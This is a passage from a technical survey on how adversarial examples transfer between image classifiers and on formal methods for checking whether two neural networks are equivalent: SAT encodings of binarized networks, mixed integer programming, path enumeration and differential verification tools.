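- L₀: the smallest loss that either network has for the chosen label on any unperturbed input. A high value means that neither network is close to choosing that label.
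- ε: the perturbation radius, in Euclidean length.
- B: an upper limit on the length of either network's loss gradient.
- S: the largest cosine between the two gradients on any input.
- β: a limit on how fast the gradients change. Moving the input a distance d changes each gradient by at most βd, so a small β means a smooth network.

The bound holds only if the denominator is positive. With L₁ = L₂ = 0.05, L₀ = 4, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 1, the bound is 5.7% if the gradients align perfectly somewhere (S = 1) and 4.9% if S = 0. With β = 8, the bound for S = 0 rises to 34%, and there is no bound for S = 1 because the denominator is zero. Perpendicular gradients therefore offer little protection when the networks aren't smooth, because the gradients may line up again a short distance away.

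The paper's training experiments are consistent with this. In these experiments, groups of networks were trained together on CIFAR-10 and then attacked directly with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps within a permitted radius, here 0.01. A group trained only to reduce the cosine between its networks' gradients scored 0.0% under attack, while a group also trained for smoothness scored 50.5%. These figures measure robustness, so they are indirect evidence about transfer.

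The bound is hard to apply to real classifiers. L₀ covers every input, including genuine images of the chosen class, where the loss is close to zero, so the bound is informative only on a restricted set of inputs. A ReLU network's gradient also jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so in general no finite β exists. The formula doesn't include the training data, so a new training set can change the bound only by changing the networks' losses, gradients or smoothness.

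### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that almost never transfer. His source network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and he trained ten more networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. To find images that fool the source but not the other ten, his attack minimises the source's loss on a chosen wrong label plus the average loss of the ten on the true label. He tested transfer on a newly trained network not used in the attack.

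| Attack | Radius | Fooled the source | Transferred with the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 8/255, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | 8/255, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 2.5, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's | 2.5, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He calls these examples bugs, meaning quirks of one classifier that don't reflect the data. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his maximum-norm examples, the new network gave the correct label to only 2.5% of ordinary test images. It gave 75.9% of them the label that the fixed rule assigned to the visible object, so it had learned from shapes.

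His replication with ordinary attacks also complicates the original result. With the maximum-norm attack, the new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the rule's label 40.4% of the time, so it followed shapes more often than fragile features. With the Euclidean attack, it gave the correct label more often, 33.2% of the time compared with 27.3% for the rule's label. Engstrom and his co-authors report that their own networks relied more on the fragile features, so the balance seems to depend on the attack.

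A toy problem shows how bugs can arise without any fragile feature in the data. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even under perturbations of 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

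If memorised label errors cause the weakness, a network trained on a new sample would memorise different errors, and many adversarial examples should fail to transfer. The shared-features explanation predicts that many would transfer. Training two networks on separate samples of these squares would test the two explanations.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Fixing every bug would still leave the examples that come from useful features. They also take the result as support for their view, because a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

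This answer is sound, but it means that fragile features explain only the adversarial examples that an ordinary attack tends to find and that other networks share. The argument would also become circular if transfer were the test of whether an example uses a feature. The relabelling experiment avoids this because it measures accuracy on ordinary images.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both sides' experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on relabelled images scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. When the examples were built not to transfer, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing.

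They then estimated how common bugs are in an ordinary attack. For each source network, they trained four more with different random seeds and measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the original and chosen classes. The result is near 0 if the other networks barely react to the perturbation, and near 1 if they react as if the image had changed class.

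| Radius | Successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Small perturbations therefore mostly exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit something the networks share. This also fits the boundary explanation, since a larger perturbation can go further past the source network's boundary.

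The non-transferring examples are also unstable. After small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, the source network classified 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. The non-transferring examples lie in sharply curved parts of the loss. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flatter losses, cut the share below 0.10 at radius 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. As in Nakkiran's experiment, the networks had different seeds but the same training data.

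Another of their results shows that a training set doesn't fully determine which features a network learns. Ilyas and colleagues also built training images meant to contain only robust features. In Crawford's replication, an ordinary network trained on such images scored 42.2% under attack at radius 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At 8/255 it scored only 2.0%, while a network trained on adversarial examples scored 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues say that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Their own analysis suggests that the network found new fragile features in the supposedly robust images.

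*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another cause. A network in superposition represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. The resulting errors should transfer between networks trained on similar data if the pattern of interference depends mainly on the data, but should rarely transfer if it depends on the training run.

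### Shared errors without a shared function

Networks can share errors without computing the same function. The linear and quadratic models differ in accuracy on ordinary 3s and 7s, so they can't be top-1 equivalent, but most adversarial examples transfer between them, as with the ten-input classifiers F₁ and F₃.

Nakkiran's results show the same thing close to individual images. At radius 8/255, more than half of the ordinary attacks transfer with the same wrong label. For about 98% of the images, his attack at that radius finds a counterexample to local top-1 equivalence, a perturbed image that the source network gives the chosen label and the new network doesn't. A local equivalence check would therefore fail around nearly all of these images, even though both networks learned from the same data.

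## Checking equivalence over all inputs with a Boolean formula

To check that two networks agree on every input, a solver needs an exact description of both. Binarized neural networks (BNNs) can be described exactly using only true-or-false variables, because every unit outputs either +1 or −1. Narodytska and colleagues developed what was, to their knowledge, the first exact Boolean encoding used to verify a deep network. A SAT solver can then search for an input that the two networks label differently.

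### A unit as a threshold on a whole number

A BNN is a chain of blocks. Inside a block, each unit processes its ±1 inputs in three steps:

1. It forms a sum s of the inputs with weights of +1 or −1, and adds a real constant b.
2. Batch normalization rescales the result to z = α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ. Here μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation measured during training, and α and γ are learned constants.
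3. The unit outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

Eraşcu and Postovan (2022), in *Verification of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, object that some of these values are real although the method claims to use only binary ones. However, the real values stay inside the block, and the encoding can eliminate them. If α is positive, z ≥ 0 exactly when

s ≥ T, where T = μ − b − σγ/α.

The sum s is a whole number, so it reaches T exactly when it reaches T rounded up. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and T is rounded down instead. If α is zero, the unit's output is constant.

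The paper's example is a unit that has two inputs and computes s = x₁ − x₂, with b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. Its threshold is −0.1 + 0.5 − 1.667 = −1.267, which rounds up to −1. The table compares this unit with two altered versions, whose thresholds are −0.4 and 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Threshold −1.267 | Threshold −0.4 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
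| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Moving the threshold to −0.4 doesn't change the function, although −0.4 rounds up to 0 instead of −1. The sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, so any threshold above −2 and up to 0 gives the same function. Moving the threshold to 1 changes the output on two of the four inputs.

The training data affect the threshold directly, because μ and σ come from the training run. Raising μ from −0.1 to 0.767 gives a threshold of −0.4, and raising μ to 2.167 gives a threshold of 1. Two BNNs could therefore have slightly different training statistics and still compute the same function if their ±1 weights match. Separately trained networks will usually differ in those weights too.

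The gap between possible sums also protects the result against rounding errors in the deployed network. In the example, every possible sum is at least 0.733 away from −1.267, so a floating-point error in the seventh decimal place cannot change the output. The mismatch between real and computer arithmetic is therefore less likely to invalidate a proof about a BNN than a proof about another kind of network.

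### Counting with clauses

SAT solvers take a formula as a set of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". To write a unit in this form, let pⱼ be true if xⱼ = +1 and false if xⱼ = −1. An input with weight +1 adds 1 to the sum when pⱼ is true, and an input with weight −1 adds 1 when pⱼ is false. Every other input subtracts 1.

With n inputs, s is therefore twice the number of inputs that add 1, minus n. If C is the rounded threshold, the unit outputs +1 when at least D inputs add 1, where D is (C + n)/2 rounded up. For the example unit, D is 1 at the first two thresholds and 2 at the last.

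Translating whole-number arithmetic directly into clauses would make the formula very large. Narodytska and colleagues use sequential counters instead, which keep a running count. Let lᵢ mean that input i adds 1, and let r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i inputs do. Then

r(i, j) ⟺ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)),

where ∨ means "or". The count has reached j if it had already done so before input i, or if it stood at j − 1 and input i adds one more. The unit's output v is true exactly when r(n, D) is true.

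For the example unit, l₁ is p₁ and l₂ is ¬p₂ ("not p₂"). With D = 1 the counter reduces to v ⟺ p₁ ∨ ¬p₂, which takes three clauses:

- ¬v ∨ p₁ ∨ ¬p₂
- v ∨ ¬p₁
- v ∨ p₂

With D = 2 it reduces to v ⟺ p₁ ∧ ¬p₂.

The last block scores each class and returns the one with the highest score. The encoding assumes no ties. Comparing two classes again means checking whether a count reaches a threshold. In the paper's example, the scores are x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and −x₁ + x₂ + 0.2. Class 1 wins when x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.35, which happens only for x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1.

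### Two networks on one input

Write BNN₁(x, o₁) for the clauses that hold exactly when the first network gives input x the label o₁, and BNN₂(x, o₂) for those of the second. The equivalence check, formula (14) in the paper, is

(LB ≤ xᵢ ≤ UB for every pixel i) ∧ BNN₁(x, o₁) ∧ BNN₂(x, o₂) ∧ (o₁ ≠ o₂).

LB and UB are the lowest and highest valid pixel values. The two networks share the input variables but have separate counters and outputs. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the networks are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns an image on which they disagree.

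The example unit can stand in for a whole network, with its output as the label. Comparing thresholds −1.267 and −0.4 gives

(v ⟺ p₁ ∨ ¬p₂) ∧ (v′ ⟺ p₁ ∨ ¬p₂) ∧ (v ≠ v′).

Suppose the solver tries v true and v′ false. A false v′ forces p₁ to be false and p₂ to be true, but these values make v false, contradicting the assumption. Trying v false and v′ true also leads to a contradiction, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the units are equivalent. For the threshold of 1, the middle part becomes v′ ⟺ p₁ ∧ ¬p₂. Setting both p₁ and p₂ to true now makes v true and v′ false, so the solver returns a disagreement at x₁ = x₂ = +1. It could equally have returned the other disagreement, at x₁ = x₂ = −1.

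The networks in the paper's experiments take real images and first convert each grey pixel to ±1, using batch normalization and then the sign function. Two networks trained on different images could use different thresholds for the same pixel. Thresholds of 127.3 and 127.8 would have the same effect, because grey levels are whole numbers and none lies between them, but thresholds of 127.3 and 129.6 would convert grey levels 128 and 129 differently. The solver must therefore search over grey levels, not just the converted bits.

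The check covers every input within the pixel limits, so narrowing those limits to within ε of a known image's pixel values restricts the check to inputs near that image.

### What the experiments tested

Narodytska and colleagues tested local robustness, not equivalence, in their experiments. They used three datasets: MNIST, MNIST with rotated digits (MNIST-rot), and MNIST with patches of photographs behind the digits (MNIST-back-image). The network had four internal blocks, with 200 units in the first and 100 in each of the others, followed by an output block. From each test set they picked 200 images that the network labelled correctly, 20 per digit.

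For each image, the solver had 300 seconds to find an adversarial example or prove that none existed. To shorten the search, it first tried changing only the half of the pixels that seemed to matter most to the network's decision, and then all of them. The radii were 1, 3 and 5 grey levels. The table gives how many of the 200 images the plain SAT method settled.

| Dataset | Radius 1 | Radius 3 | Radius 5 |
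|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 180 | 187 | 191 |
| MNIST-rot | 179 | 193 | 196 |
| MNIST-back-image | 191 | 107 | 104 |
| MNIST-back-image, proved robust | 138 | 20 | 3 |

An image counts as settled if the solver either found an adversarial example or proved the image robust. The paper reports the number of proofs only for MNIST-back-image. At radius 1, the solver proved 138 images robust, found adversarial examples for 53 and ran out of time on nine. At radius 5, it proved three images robust, found adversarial examples for 101 and left 96 unsettled.

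Integer programming settled fewer images on the same networks in every case. For example, it settled 130 on MNIST at radius 1. A third method split the SAT formula after the first block. The solver proposes values for the first block's outputs and checks whether the remaining blocks can turn them into a wrong label. If they can't, it identifies which proposed values caused the failure and rules out every proposal that contains them. On MNIST at radius 1, this method averaged 34 seconds per settled image, compared with 77 for plain SAT, but it settled only 171 images.

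These results are weak evidence about how formula (14) would perform. The robustness formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. Before any simplification, a single first-layer unit with 784 inputs and D near 392 needs about 784 × 392, or 307,000, counter variables, and 200 such units need about 61 million. The robustness formulas were probably much smaller than this because a tiny radius leaves most converted pixels fixed, so most of the counting is done in advance. A check over all images fixes no pixels, and it needs the counters of two networks.

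The results are also difficult to reproduce. Eraşcu and Postovan found no public code for this paper or for *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks*, and too little detail about the networks in either paper. The latter paper reports that even a medium-sized network with 784 inputs produces formulas that are hard for a SAT solver.

### Checking BNNs as circuits

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, independently reduced BNNs to SAT by treating them as digital circuits. Chip designers have long needed to check that an optimised circuit still computes the same function as the original. They feed both circuits the same inputs and add gates that output 1 if any pair of corresponding outputs differs. The two designs are equivalent if this combined circuit, called a miter, always outputs 0.

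SAT researchers still use such problems as benchmarks. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a set of 36. If a formula in this set is unsatisfiable, the two computations it encodes are equivalent. Formula (14) has the same structure but encodes networks instead of circuits.

Cheng and colleagues built each miter from one network and a circuit that tests for a forbidden combination of inputs and outputs. For example, a network that reads traffic signs should not score the same image highly as both a stop sign and a priority-road sign. Replacing the test circuit with a second network and a comparison of the two networks' labels would check equivalence, but they did not try this.

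Their main contribution is a way to make the circuit smaller. Units in the same layer often have identical weights on some of their inputs, so the circuit can count the matches on those inputs once and reuse the result. Finding the best way to share counts is itself NP-hard, so they use a fast approximate search. In most cases, sharing at least halved the solving time. On a traffic-sign network with 2,352 inputs and three layers of 1,000 units, the method ran out of memory without sharing and finished in under ten minutes with it.

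These checks leave every input bit free, so they show that a SAT solver can answer some questions about a BNN's whole domain. For the largest network, however, the solver only found inputs that met the conditions and never proved that no such input exists. The study reports two such proofs for other networks. One shows that two classes of an MNIST network with 100 units in its last hidden layer cannot both score at least 90. This may follow from the last layer alone. At each unit where the two classes have opposite weights, only one can gain a point. If there are more than about 20 such units, the scores cannot both reach 90, whatever the earlier layers output. The other proof concerns a similar property of a traffic-sign network. A proof that two separately trained networks are equivalent could rarely use such a shortcut.

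Cheng and colleagues also prove that finding a violation is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic formula made of three-part clauses into a BNN with one unit per clause. The clause "x₃ or not x₅ or x₆" becomes a unit that computes −x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − 2, which is positive only if the clause is false. The construction extends to equivalence. If one network outputs "yes" exactly when every clause is true and another always outputs "no", the two are equivalent exactly when no input makes every clause true. Therefore, no method can check all BNN pairs quickly unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

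### Making the formulas easier to solve

Narodytska's slides, *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, give a practical limit of about 200,000 parameters for SAT checks of BNNs, even when checking robustness with a very small radius. One difficulty is the "if and only if" constraint that links each unit's count to its output. The solver can deduce nothing from this constraint until the output or enough of the inputs are set, so it has to guess many values before it reaches a contradiction.

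The slides propose training networks that are easier to verify. If training can also set weights to 0, many inputs drop out of the sums and the counters become shorter. Allowing zero weights in a network of 200,000 parameters, trained on digits with photographic backgrounds, left about 26,000 non-zero weights and raised accuracy from 73.0% to 75.2%. Zero weights and two other changes to training together reduced the number of clauses from about 3 million to about 50,000.

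One of those changes makes units more likely to give the same output throughout the region under test, which lets the solver treat them as constants. About 20% of the units in the smaller network became constant, and about 40% in a larger one. This technique suits local checks better than global ones, because a unit that gives the same output on every possible input contributes nothing to the classification, and a useful network cannot have many such units. Zero weights, however, shorten the formula for both kinds of check.

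### The gap in 2018

The 2018 survey by Leofante and colleagues includes a table of the literature covering five types of network: BNNs, ReLU networks, ReLU networks with pooling (layers that summarise neighbouring values), deep networks with any kind of unit, and mostly shallow networks. The only entry in the equivalence column is the paper by Narodytska and colleagues, in the row for BNNs.

Even the filled cell describes an encoding with no reported run. The table separates local from global results for properties that constrain a single network's outputs, such as robustness. It does not separate them for equivalence because there were too few papers to divide. The BNN row lists the paper by Cheng and colleagues as global work on a single network.

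### Full-domain checks for ReLU networks

In 2022, Eleftheriadis and colleagues addressed the cell for ReLU networks by writing both networks and the negated equivalence condition as one SMT formula. They ran Z3, a general-purpose solver, on the formula with a limit of ten minutes per check. The formula has the same structure as (14), but its variables are real numbers and each ReLU adds a choice between two cases.

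In their smallest task, the input is a string of ten bits, and the label is "true" if the string contains at least three 1s in a row. They trained eight networks with one hidden layer and eight with two, and compared them in pairs. For every pair, the solver took at most 1.13 seconds to find an input on which the raw scores differed. Checking top-1 equivalence took much longer.

| Hidden units in the one-layer network | Hidden units in the two-layer network | Top-1 equivalent? | Time |
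|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 + 5 | No | 0.23 s |
| 20 | 10 + 10 | No | 0.4 s |
| 35 | 15 + 15 | Yes | 182 s |
| 50 | 20 + 20 | No | 86 s |
| 100 | 30 + 30 | No | 240 s |
| 150 | 40 + 40 | No | 450 s |
| 200 | 50 + 50 | Unknown | Time ran out |
| 300 | 60 + 60 | Unknown | Time ran out |

The third pair shows that two networks with different architectures can be top-1 equivalent over a whole domain. This is plausible for the task because a simple rule fixes the correct label of every string, and both networks may have learned it perfectly. If they did, neither makes mistakes, so there are no adversarial examples to transfer. Image classification has no such rule for the noise images that make up nearly all of its domain.

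The solving times are long for a domain of only 1,024 ten-bit strings. Running both networks on every string would take a fraction of a second. The solver's running time grows with the number of ReLUs and depends on how the formula encodes them. Exhaustive testing is better for so few inputs, but it becomes impossible well before the input reaches 784 pixels.

On MNIST, the solver found an input that the two networks label differently for four of five pairs, in 17 to 118 seconds, and ran out of memory on the fifth. These inputs may be noise, so they don't show that the networks label digits differently.

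Proving agreement was much harder than finding disagreement, even for near copies. The solver took less than three seconds to prove that an MNIST network with 7,960 parameters was top-1 equivalent to an exact copy. After the researchers altered one parameter of the copy by at most 0.1, the same check ran out of time. With two altered parameters, the solver could no longer prove even tolerance equivalence, although the tolerances were generous (5 for the sum of the score differences and 10 for the largest). The method can refute equivalence between separately trained networks fairly often, but it works poorly on slightly altered copies, which are the most likely to be equivalent.

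### Giving the problem to existing verifiers

Eleftheriadis and colleagues next planned to join the two networks in parallel and try established verifiers on the combined network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) presents a general construction of this kind for properties that compare several runs of one network.

Their construction adds two small networks with hand-set weights. The input network turns a point in a box into the inputs to compare, and a copy of the network under test runs on each. The output network combines the results into a single number, which is at least zero exactly when the property holds. The verifier only has to prove that this number is at least zero everywhere in the box. For a version of global robustness, the input network takes an image x and a perturbation τ and passes on x and x + τ, clipped to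 the valid pixel range. The output network subtracts the largest change in any class score from the permitted change.

Their five examples cover global robustness in two versions, monotonicity, fairness and a limit on how fast the scores can change, but not equivalence. Adapting the construction is simple, though: run two different networks F and G on the same x. For tolerance equivalence, the output network computes

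δ − maxⱼ |Fⱼ(x) − Gⱼ(x)|,

where j runs over the classes. ReLUs can compute this exactly, since |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a) and max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). The networks are tolerance equivalent if the result is always positive.

For top-1 equivalence, the output network can compute

S(x) = maxⱼ min(Fⱼ − maxᵢ≠ⱼ Fᵢ, Gⱼ − maxᵢ≠ⱼ Gᵢ).

The two terms inside the minimum are class j's output minus the largest output among the other classes, in F and in G respectively. S(x) is at least zero exactly when some class has the largest output, or ties for it, in both networks.

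This property is difficult for verifiers that rely on approximate bounds. Wherever F switches from one label to another, two classes tie, so no class has a positive lead and S(x) cannot exceed zero. The minimum of S over the whole domain is therefore zero even for two identical networks, and a verifier that estimates it as 0.001 too low cannot prove them equivalent. For example, comparing the toy edge detector with constant 0.05 to itself gives S(x) = |max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.05|, which is zero when the brightness difference is 0.05. A tolerance check leaves room for error as long as δ is larger than the true difference between the scores. A BNN check by SAT needs no such room because the encoding is exact.

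In principle, this construction could also cover the 2018 table's empty cells for pooling and other layers. According to Boetius and Leue, the verifier α,β-CROWN already accepts general computational graphs, which can include such layers. By contrast, Eleftheriadis and colleagues' encoding covers ReLU and hard tanh, a piecewise linear unit, because most SAT and SMT solvers cannot handle the exponentials in softmax, sigmoid or ordinary tanh. For the ReLU cell, there are now results over the full input domain for small networks. For the pooling and smooth-unit cells, there is a workable formulation, but none of these papers reports an equivalence proof.

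## Checking equivalence of ReLU networks

True-or-false variables are enough to describe the units of a BNN, but not ReLUs, which output real numbers. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and every method for checking ReLU networks relies on this. The methods differ mainly in how they handle the two networks. Mixed integer programming and SMT encode both networks as one problem. Geometric path enumeration runs one network after the other on small pieces of the input region. Differential verification runs both side by side and bounds the difference between matching units.

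A single pair of units is enough to compare these approaches. Let the pixels x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and u′ = max(0, 0.9x₁ − x₂).

The first unit comes from the toy edge detector, and the second from a copy in which retraining changed one weight from 1 to 0.9. The difference u − u′ is never negative and reaches its maximum of 0.1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

### Both networks in one problem

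Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, write both networks as one mixed integer program. Their tool is MILPEquiv. Suppose a ReLU has input s and output y, and s is known to lie between m and M, with m negative and M positive. A variable b, which must be 0 or 1, records the side of zero:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ M·b, y ≤ s − m·(1 − b).

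If b = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If b = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal s.

The limits m and M matter because the solver starts by letting b take fractional values. When s = 0 and b = 0.5, the true output is 0, but the constraints allow y to be as high as 0.5 with limits of −1 and 1, or 0.05 with limits of −0.1 and 0.1. MILPEquiv therefore tightens the limits by solving small programs that cover a few layers at a time, and drops b when s can only be on one side of zero.

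The two networks share their input variables, and the solver maximises a score for how badly they violate equivalence. For tolerance equivalence, the score is the distance between the two output vectors. For the pair of units above, the solver would return 0.1 and the picture (1, 0), whereas a solver that looks for any violation might return a tiny violation.

The paper also introduces a looser property, top-k equivalence, which requires the reference network's top-scoring class to be among the second network's k highest-scoring classes. This is useful for judging whether a compressed network makes sensible mistakes, but for k of 2 or more it doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples transfer. For example, the reference network might label a perturbed 4 as a 9 while the second network ranks 4 first and 9 second. These outputs satisfy the top-2 condition, but the adversarial example doesn't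 transfer.

Mixed integer programs can't express "strictly greater than", so MILPEquiv requires the reference network's highest score to exceed the others by at least a small fixed amount. It therefore misses disagreements on inputs where the lead is smaller.

Kleine Büning and colleagues check equivalence only in regions around training images. They group the images into clusters, split any cluster that contains more than one label, and check the inputs within a radius around each cluster's centre. In their experiments, they used two existing methods to compress a network trained on small images of handwritten digits. They describe this as the first use of verification to test whether compression produces equivalent networks.

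Eleftheriadis and colleagues also encode both networks in one formula, but they use an SMT solver to answer a yes-or-no question. Besides the top-1 checks on bit strings and digits described above, they tested tolerance equivalence. For each of the five pairs of MNIST networks, which had 10 to 200 units per hidden layer, the solver found an input within two minutes on which some class score differed by at least 10. These inputs could also be any pixel arrays, so they may be noise.

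They also compared versions of a steering controller with six inputs, saved after 30, 35 and 40 passes through the training data. For each pair, the solver found some difference in about two seconds. But it couldn't determine within ten minutes whether the steering outputs ever differed by 0.5, about a quarter of the output's range.

### Cutting the input region into pieces

Geometric path enumeration pushes a whole set of inputs through a network. Teuber and colleagues extended it to two networks in 2021 with a tool called NNEquiv. The method stores the inputs as a star set, which consists of a centre, a list of directions and linear constraints on how far to move along them. A layer's weighted sums map a star set exactly to another star set. The method splits the set in two wherever a ReLU's input could fall on either side of zero, and follows each part separately.

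NNEquiv runs the reference network first. For each piece that results, it returns to the original inputs in that piece and runs them through the second network, which may cut the piece further. On every final piece, both networks are linear functions of the same input, so a linear program can find their largest difference. The pair of units above gives three pieces:

| Piece | u − u′ | Largest value |
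|---|---|---|
| x₂ below 0.9x₁ | 0.1x₁ | 0.1 |
| x₂ between 0.9x₁ and x₁ | x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 |
| x₂ above x₁ | 0 | 0 |

To check top-1 equivalence, NNEquiv splits each piece again by which class the reference network ranks first, then checks that no other class scores higher than it in the second network.

The middle piece contains only 5% of all possible pictures. If the weights differed by 0.0001 instead of 0.1, it would contain 0.005%. Nearly identical networks produce many such slivers because their matching ReLUs cut the region in almost the same place. The slivers add computation and can make a linear programming solver unreliable. In one case, the solver returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before.

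The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so NNEquiv first approximates the ReLUs and makes further cuts only where the approximation is too loose for a proof. This and related shortcuts reduced the total time for nine test pairs from about 15 hours to 26 minutes.

Four of the pairs were aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, and the other five were digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs. The second network in each pair came from retraining or student-teacher training. The table gives the time in seconds to prove equivalence, with a limit of three hours.

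| Pairs | Property | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, retrained | Tolerance 0.05 | 167 and 327 | Time ran out on both |
| Collision avoidance, student | Tolerance 0.05 | 85 and 109 | Time ran out, and 320 |
| Digits | Tolerance 15 | 36 | 20 |
| Digits, four pairs | Top-1 | 14, 95, 13 and 707 | 4, 4, 26 and 386 |

These proofs cover bounded regions, which the researchers chose to be difficult for NNEquiv without approximation. NNEquiv was faster on the networks with few inputs, while MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five digit pairs.

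NNEquiv was much better than MILPEquiv at finding counterexamples. For each of nine pairs of networks, random sampling had already found 100 inputs on which the two networks weren't equivalent, and each input became the centre of a small test region. In two minutes per region, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of the 900 regions and MILPEquiv in 305. The sampled inputs also show that none of the pairs was equivalent over its whole domain, although the networks had been trained to be similar.

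### Bounding the difference between matching units

A verifier could bound each network's outputs separately and subtract the bounds. For the pair of units, u lies between 0 and 1 and u′ between 0 and 0.9, so this method gives a range of −0.9 to 1 for u − u′. This is far wider than the true range of 0 to 0.1, because the method ignores that both units receive the same picture.

Differential verification starts instead from the difference before the ReLUs:

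(x₁ − x₂) − (0.9x₁ − x₂) = 0.1x₁.

The two sums mostly cancel, leaving a value between 0 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs or reverses its sign, so u − u′ also lies between 0 and 0.1.

Tracking how each unit depends on the input tightens separate bounds, but they remain loose. A zonotope describes each value as a linear expression plus bounded error terms. For u, it replaces the ReLU with 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25 and an error of up to 0.25. For u′, the error is up to 0.24. The linear expressions nearly cancel when subtracted, but the method treats the two errors as unrelated, so it has to add them.

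| How the method bounds u − u′ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract separate intervals | −0.9 | 1 |
| Subtract separate zonotopes | −0.50 | 0.57 |
| Bound the difference directly | 0 | 0.1 |

The method repeats this at every layer. If x and y are the values of the two networks' units in one layer, and W₁ and W₂ are the next layer's weights, then

W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y.

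The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. The networks' constants also add a difference. If the copy's weights are nearly the same, the second term stays small.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced this approach in 2020 with ReluDiff and refined it the same year in NeuroDiff. Both tools describe the differences with intervals whose endpoints are linear expressions in the input. Their benchmark included pairs in which the second network was a copy of the first with its weights rounded from 32 to 16 bits.

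ReluDiff depends heavily on the two networks having similar weights. Teuber and colleagues ran it on collision-avoidance networks. It quickly proved equivalence for copies with rounded weights, which differed from the originals by 0.00009 on average. For retrained copies, whose weights differed by 0.48 on average, it was slower than NNEquiv and ran out of time at the smaller tolerances.

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues replaced the intervals with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. It tracks one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits the input region in half and tries again. Its rule for ReLUs is slightly looser than the reasoning above and would give −0.1 to 0.1 for the example.

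The experiments compared VeryDiff with other tools, including the general-purpose verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on tolerance equivalence. Each query consisted of one pair of networks and one input region, and had a two-minute limit. The 306 collision-avoidance queries paired networks with copies that had 5% to 30% of their units removed, and used a tolerance of 0.05. The 701 digit queries used an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a copy with 5% of its units removed and a tolerance of 1. Their input regions either allowed small changes to every pixel of a known image or let 15 to 24 chosen pixels take any value.

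| Tool | Collision avoidance: proved | Collision avoidance: refuted | Digits: proved | Digits: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | Not fully tested | Not fully tested |

For the collision-avoidance networks, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was about 15-fold on queries that both tools settled. For the digit-recognition networks, tracking the difference between the two networks being compared was essential, and VeryDiff proved only 23 queries without it.

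NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, which requires only one chosen class score to stay close, so it needed a separate comparison. NeuroDiff proved 121 of 338 collision-avoidance queries and 410 of 1,089 digit queries, while VeryDiff proved 169 and 457.

α,β-CROWN refuted more digit queries than VeryDiff, probably because it begins with an adversarial attack. This matters for separately trained networks, since "not equivalent" is the likely answer for them. All of these proofs also come with a caveat about rounding. According to Teuber and colleagues, no equivalence checker available at the time had a principled argument that its results hold in floating-point arithmetic.

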